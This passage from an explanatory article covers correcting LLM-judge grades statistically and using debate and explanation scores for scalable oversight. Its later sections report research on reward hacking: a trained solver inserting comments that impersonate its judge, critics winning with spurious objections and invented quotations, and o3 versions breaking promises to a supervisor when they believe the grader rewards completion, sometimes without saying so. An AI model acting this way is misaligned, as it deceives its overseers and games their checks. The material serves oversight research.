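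Let $\tilde g_i$ be the model's grades for the $N$ explanations in the large set, and let $g_j$ and $y_j$ be the model's and people's grades for the $n$ explanations in the small one. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde g_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j - y_j),$$

and its 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{g-y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{g}}{N}},$$

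where $\hat\sigma^2_{g-y}$ is the variance of the differences between the model's and people's grades and $\hat\sigma^2_g$ is the variance of the model's grades. When $N$ is large, the width depends mostly on how consistent the differences are. A grader that was always too generous by the same amount would cause no trouble.

Suppose the grader passes 543 of 1,000 explanations from protocol B, and experts grade another 100. They pass 45 of these. The grader passes 41 of those 45, but also 14 of the 55 that the experts fail, so it passes 55 in total and is 10 points too generous. The corrected estimate is 54.3 − 10 = 44.3%. The grader was too generous in 14 cases, too strict in 4 and right in 82, so the differences have a variance of 0.17. The margin of error is

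$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17}{100} + \frac{0.248}{1000}} \approx 0.087.$$

The table compares this result with other ways of using the same grades. All the intervals come from the standard formulas for large samples.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 54.3% | 51.2% to 57.4% |
| 100 human grades alone | 45.0% | 35.2% to 54.8% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 43.9% | 31.7% to 56.2% |
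| Prediction-powered inference | 44.3% | 35.6% to 53.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight | 44.6% | 37.0% to 52.2% |

The grader alone has by far the narrowest interval, and it's the only one that misses the true rate of 45%.

The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023). It starts from the human average and adds only part of what the large set contributes:

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda(\bar{\tilde g} - \bar g),$$

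where the bars stand for averages. A weight $\lambda$ of 0 ignores the large set, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely the two sets of grades move together and is about 0.6 here. If the grader is poor, the best weight is close to 0, so the estimate falls back on the human grades instead of becoming wildly uncertain.

In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction does worse than ignoring the model's grades. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between chatbot answers, with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for prediction-powered inference with the tuned weight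 and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen. In three of the six combinations of judge and models, intervals based on the judge's grades alone never contained the true rate.

Rogan-Gladen is better when the human-graded sample has a different share of right explanations from the large set. This would happen if researchers checked the grader on a set built so that half the explanations were right, or on explanations of planted errors. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains unbiased in this case, unlike prediction-powered inference. In a similar test, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports an average bias below 0.7 points for Rogan-Gladen and up to 14 points for its own calibration method. But this advantage depends on the grader making mistakes at the same rates in both sets. If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated false acceptance rate will be too low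 and the corrected score too high.

### How many human grades a model can save

In the example, the tuned method makes 100 human grades as informative as about 164. Adding more model grades would improve this only slightly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes/no grades, no unbiased method can multiply the value of a random human sample by more than

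$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's grades and people's. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.43, so even with unlimited model grades, the 100 human grades could never be worth more than about 176.

They also show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people less often than the system under evaluation is right, so a model judge can then save at most half of the human labels. In their experiments, the best possible saving was usually smaller, and it exceeded half only when strong models judged a much weaker one. For debate, this limit would apply if a protocol's explanations were right 95% of the time and the grader agreed with people on only 90% of them. It's less of a worry for protocols that are often wrong.

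The limit also doesn't hold when grading is much easier than the original task, which is a good argument for reference explanations. If a grader matched the 96.7% agreement from AdvancedMathBench on both right and wrong explanations, and half the explanations were right, each human grade could be worth nearly eight human grades without the grader.

Dorner and colleagues point out that even a grader that agrees with human labels 90% of the time may not reduce the number of human labels needed. Its scores can also be up to 10 points too high or too low, so in the worst case it can reverse the ranking of two systems whose true scores are less than 20 points apart.

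Comparing two protocols takes more human grades than scoring one. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to estimate the difference between two systems that worked on the same inputs. People and a model score both systems' outputs, and the method uses the human scores to correct the model's average difference. The share of human labels this saves is roughly the squared correlation between the model's score differences and people's. In tests on machine translation, 95% confidence intervals based on one language model's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. Using the same inputs for both systems nearly always gave more precise results than using different ones.

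Confirming a five-point gap like the one between A and B takes many human grades. If people's grades of the two explanations for each answer were unrelated, they would have to grade both explanations for about 760 answers to get a margin of error of five points. Using a model whose score differences had a squared correlation of 0.43 with people's would reduce this to about 435. The number needed may be lower, because some errors are easy for both protocols to explain and others are hard for both. But ReaLMistake has only about 650 faulty answers, so a small lead on it would be weak evidence about other answers even if people graded every explanation.

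Sometimes it's better to spend the whole budget on human grades. Lee and colleagues calculated that, when a judge's two error rates are equal, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the same number of human labels directly only if those rates are below about 15%, even with unlimited model grades. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simple human sample organised by a model's scores, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their cost. For example, researchers could draw separate samples from the explanations that the grader passed and failed, so that people see enough of both.

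### Reporting an alignment rate

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against the common practice of showing that a judge agrees well with people and then running significance tests on its raw scores. For many numerical measures in his simulations, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks significant. He also demonstrates a false finding with a real judge that had passed the usual check for "substantial agreement".

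He suggests that a judge is worth using with a correction if its squared correlation with people is at least 0.4, and is too poor to use below 0.2. The grader in the example would only just qualify. His software does not compute statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, which is a bare minimum. Gao and colleagues found that a standard significance test can raise too many false alarms when there are few human labels. They found that a permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random, is safer.

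In a checklist, Fiedler asks researchers to report whether and how they corrected the scores, whether they used the same human-labelled data for all systems, and what kinds of uncertainty their intervals include. They should also report both error rates and weaken their claims if the judge is poor. They should not instead switch to whichever correction gives the best result.

To interpret an alignment rate, a reader needs to know which model graded the explanations and with what prompt, since changing either can produce very different scores. The reader also needs the sample sizes for the model's grades and for people's, and the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections under each protocol. A single agreement rate for all explanations can hide differences in these errors between protocols that reverse a ranking.

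The correction also depends on who the human graders were. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), one judge's scores for the same summaries correlated at 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowd workers'. A correction moves the score towards whatever standard the human graders used, so it can't make up for graders who looked for the wrong thing.

Finally, the margin of error should be calculated for the difference between the protocols and include the error from the small human sample. Suppose experts also grade 100 explanations from protocol A and pass 50, and the grader passes 45 of those 50 and 5 of the other 50. With the tuned method, A's corrected rate is 50.0% and B's is 44.6%. The correction removes B's false lead. But A's lead of 5.4 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so 200 human grades aren't enough to tell which protocol explains errors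 better.

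## What explanation scores offer human oversight

Expert grades are expensive, so explanation scores are worth paying for only if they give an overseer information that verdicts don't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that they do. Most experiments on scalable oversight test whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects an answer, but few test whether it found the real fault. A judge that rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason may well fail on the next one. Suppose a debate judge rejects Ana's ribbon problem because it leaves out the ribbon's purpose, and misses the real fault, which is a fraction in the solution. That judge will probably accept the next problem if it gives a purpose but still has a fraction in its solution.

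Explanation scores could also show why a protocol gets worse on harder questions. Judges may find the arguments harder to follow, or debaters may turn to misleading arguments because telling the truth no longer gives them an advantage. In the second case, training debaters to win would reward dishonesty. Verdicts get worse either way, but researchers who know the real faults can check whether the debaters still point to them.

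### Naming the error

FindTheFlaws is a group of five datasets that cover medicine, law, science, maths, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. The datasets contain long solutions or arguments, and experts have marked or described the errors in the flawed ones. Recchia and colleagues asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to decide whether each solution was correct and, if it was flawed, to name the error. A Claude Sonnet model then compared the named errors with the experts' accounts.

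The table gives the best model's result on each task, in percent. The verdict column gives F1 scores, and the other two give shares of flawed items. For the science and maths rows, the comparison comes from o3, which received both the correct and the flawed solution.

| Material | Verdicts, best model | Errors named, best model | Errors named, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 93.7 | 80.4 | 34.4 (one clinician) |
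| Graduate-level science | 79.9 | 69.1 | 78.5 (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Maths and science theorems | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.5 (o3 with the correct solution) |
| Arguments about programs, wrong verdict | 97.0 | 76.8 | 59.6 (one programmer) |
| Arguments about programs, right verdict but faulty reasons | not scored | 40.1 | 26.4 (one programmer) |

Models that were good at judging whether a solution was sound weren't always good at identifying errors. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at identifying what was wrong.

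Explanation scores are supposed to catch the case in the last row, a flawed argument that reaches the right verdict. GPT-4 had written arguments for and against 648 programs, and according to the extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025), programmers found problems in 323 of the arguments that reached the right verdict. When models had to say what was wrong with such arguments, the best one matched the programmers' account only 40% of the time, compared with 77% for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. A wrong verdict strongly suggests that something in the argument has failed, a hint that models don't have when the verdict is right.

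The 40% figure may make the model look worse than it is. Programmers matched each other's accounts even less often, and the comparison used only one person's account of each argument. If an argument had two faults, the model got no credit for naming the one that this person overlooked. Still, a grader without a reference seems likely to miss many wrong reasons behind right verdicts.

### When nobody can write the reference

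Reference explanations would help, but they exist only where people can already find the error, while scalable oversight is for answers that people can't check. This mismatch is the most serious objection to using alignment rates as evidence about oversight. Even on questions that experts can answer, good references soon become scarce.

The clinicians who reviewed the medical answers in the extended version spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, about five times as long as the annotators of ReaLMistake spent on a case. The researchers excluded 97 of the 319 questions from their results because neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. In a set of arguments about surgery, both reviewers found a fault in 598 sentences, but only one did in another 479. The reviewers' accounts also depended on what they knew. One clinician's agreement with the model fell from 69% to 58%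 after the researchers told clinicians that the model did badly on these questions.

Researchers can get around part of the problem by testing a protocol on questions that experts can answer, while hiding the experts' answers from the debaters and the judge. A common version is "sandwiching", which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) describe in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Weak judges try to match a stronger group of people by using a model whose ability lies between theirs and the stronger group's. A grader can see the experts' accounts afterwards, so it can score the reasons as well as the answers.

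This is a fair way to compare protocols, but it doesn't show that the winning protocol will also be best where no expert knows the answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that their annotated errors may differ from those made by deceptive models or models trained to debate. The best models also matched or beat the human experts on most of their datasets, so experts who know better than the model are becoming harder to find.

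Another approach is to have a weaker model grade a stronger one, as people will have to do if AI overtakes them. In *RAudit* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged whether criticism made five models' answers to 1,000 questions about cause and effect better or worse. Both judged the same responses, but three of the five models ended up in a different category under GPT-5.2, the stronger judge. A conclusion about a model's reasoning can therefore depend on how capable its grader is, so researchers need to measure how much a weak grader misses. They can do this with hidden references. The gap in ability also matters. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that debate worked best for a given gap in its oversight games, but success rates under every protocol fell as the overseen system became stronger.

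The most promising reply is to have people check single claims instead of whole answers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a computer program. A second model reviews the change and objects that one function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only the step that calls a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the program uses a different version. A person can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

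Such checks can fail too. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates for each round: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these are 10% and 5%, a false claim that someone checks gets through at most 15% of the time. A false claim that nobody checks always gets through, so it is important to choose the right one to check. The claim also has to matter, unlike the true complaint about the ribbon's purpose.

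### When a debate helps a weak judge

Debate could help by directing the judge to the claim that most needs checking. Earlier experiments gave only modest support for this. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters and compared four judge models on nine kinds of question. Debate always led to better verdicts than one-sided consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

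A harder test is whether the judge does better with a debate than by answering the question alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, most judges benefited from the debate, though giving the judges the article worked better. When the debaters and judge had the same information, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

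Debate had one clear advantage over consultancy when a model could choose its own answer. Judges were about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one after consultancy, but after a debate they rejected many more of the wrong choices and some more of the right ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests newer models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposes and defends a solution, and a copy of that model criticises it. The critic may agree or disagree, so it never has to defend a view it has rejected. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, consultancy without an assigned answer, the judge sees only the proposer's defence.

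The gains in the table are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts with correct verdicts and show how often the judge did its own checking.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
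| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a rule. Most of the benefit came from accepting fewer wrong solutions, and with a simpler prompt the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points.

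In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a programming problem that the judge got right only with a critic's help. The task was to build a tree of n connected points whose branch sizes add up to a given number, s. The program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the minimum and gave a case that fails. The judge then worked through n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

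In another case, a program worked for every n from 1 upwards but failed at n = 0. The critic identified this fault, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection. The judge's table of checks listed a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain.

The verdict shows only that the debate failed. Scoring the critic's and the judge's explanations separately would show that the critic's reason was right and the judge's was invented, so a better critic wouldn't have helped. The experiment measured how often critics correctly agreed or disagreed with a solution, but it didn't score explanations, so it doesn't show how often critics were correct for the right reason.

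Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the judge saw only the solution and this message, its verdicts matched those from the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases for the three pairs that benefited. Grading that one message would take much less work than grading a whole debate. The weakest judges gained nothing, whereas Disagreement Resolution had an advantage over debate only with the weakest judges.

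### What people learn from a debate

Model judges may be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three turns each.

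People chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. This improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. When groups of people voted, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. A single model arguing for one side didn't help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The models varied much more. Without any beliefs added to their prompts, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude's drop could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that.

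One part of the human experiment comes close to testing understanding. After reading a debate on one question, some people answered a different question about the same topic. For instance, they might read about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Across all such questions, people were right 58.4% of the time. This suggests that what they learned carried over, but the 95% interval is 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. A person could also get the second question right after learning only that supersonic airliners had existed, without following the argument about policy.

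In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. These figures don't measure whether people could explain their verdicts.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories, choose the guilty suspect and, if they wished, explain their choice. They analysed the responses qualitatively, but their main measure was which suspect people chose. Changing how one side presented its case could sway that choice even though the evidence in the story stayed the same.

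These studies therefore do not show how well people understood the reasons they read. To find out, researchers could give each participant a flawed answer and a debate about it, then ask the participant to identify the error or correct the answer. With Ana's problem, the correction would show whether the participant had noticed the fraction. A grader could compare the corrections with a reference, as it does with explanations.

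There is some evidence that the form of the discussion affects what people learn. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in human consultancies that Michael and others ran in 2023, many judges reached the wrong answer because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point out that evidence if it knows where to look.

### Errors that nobody can locate

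Researchers call an argument obfuscated when an opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the mistake. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater named Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

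Alice divides all the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he challenges an interval that contains no factor, Alice's claim about it is true and she wins. In the prime-counting debate from the original theory, Bob had unlimited computing power, so he could always point to the half with the wrong count.

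Obfuscated arguments are a problem for explanation scores too. Bob's honest explanation is that the number fails the test, so one of Alice's claims must be false. This settles the question, but a grader that requires him to identify the false claim would fail him, and no expert could write a reference explanation that identifies it either.

Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, divides the problem into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she got the direction right, and loses if she got it wrong.

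Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will most likely choose a true one, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim in the same way, his error in the next round is about 1 point. Alice can't gain much from hiding the mistake because she can't find it either.

This protection has a cost, since Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting every part of them a little. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that survives small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

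$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

An argument with a low $\rho$ is robust. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a $\rho$ of 4. An argument with 20 steps that must all be true has a $\rho$ of 20, because an error in any one step could invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect low values where a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments.

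In a debate of depth $d$, the main theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ if her argument is stable and she can answer its subclaims correctly. At a depth of 3, this minimum is 1/256 when $\rho$ is 4 and 1/160,000 when $\rho$ is 20, which would be a very weak training signal. An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average payoff low even if her argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects the claim when no stable argument exists. But the bound on the computation Bob needs contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

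These are theoretical guarantees, and an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error that the researchers have since corrected. If the protocol works in practice, it will protect the verdict but won't produce the explanation an overseer would want. A person may learn from Bob's probabilities not to trust an argument, but won't learn what to repair in it.

### Explanation scores as rewards

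A developer could use explanation scores to train models as well as test them. Training on verdicts alone can reward bad reasoning. In pilot debates about maths olympiad problems, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on problems from the preceding few months. A critic that rightly objects to such a step may then mislead a judge that decides only whether the final answer is correct.

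Rewarding explanations would penalise those steps, but a model could also learn to exploit any mistake the grader makes. The closest evidence comes from training on verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems. Its reward was the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers.

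When the model worked alone, its reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. During training, the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then added a critic, trained from the same model and rewarded whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers instead.

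The critic's explanations are less encouraging. Although one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and mention only serious flaws, by late in training it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording, as did the reviewer who wanted a purpose for Ana's ribbon. A prompt that told it to attack the solution led to the same behaviour, so the reward had overridden the instructions. Collaborative debate relies on instructions to concede good points, and training with a competitive reward might override those too.

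The researchers had to limit critics to 150 words, because critics without a limit won almost every debate by writing at length. With a weaker judge, critics often invented quotations. Letting the solver reply made that judge more reliable, so rebuttals may matter more in training than they did in the tests on code and logic. Kenton and colleagues discuss similar work by Wells and others, in which the critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

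A reference explanation should make this kind of exploitation harder, because a trivial complaint won't match the expert's account. Without a reference, training rewards whatever the grader approves of, and using a panel of graders may not help much because models share so many errors. A developer who trains on these scores would therefore need people to grade a separate set of explanations, kept out of training, to find out whether the explanations are really improving.

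A model can also learn to follow its beliefs about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To measure it, they trained copies of a model on invented documents about what its grader rewards. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another learned the reverse. Both then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores the grader, its behaviour shouldn't depend much on which documents it read.

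They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The trend was weaker on some tasks, and models with safety training may behave differently, but the result is a serious warning about training on explanation scores. If a reward-seeking reviewer came to believe that its grader rewards complaints about missing context, it might object to the ribbon even if it had noticed the fraction.

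### Correct reasons and hidden motives

Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them, so its explanations may not reveal that it is seeking reward. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy one in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they acted to satisfy a grader without reasoning explicitly about one.

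Even perfect agreement with a reference can't show whether an explanation reflects the model's own process, because it measures only faithfulness to correct reasoning. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that follows the developer's intentions behaves identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. Both would name the fraction in Ana's solution and get full marks. A high explanation score is therefore no evidence that a model is honest about its motives. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to change what each believes the grader will reward and see whether its answer changes.
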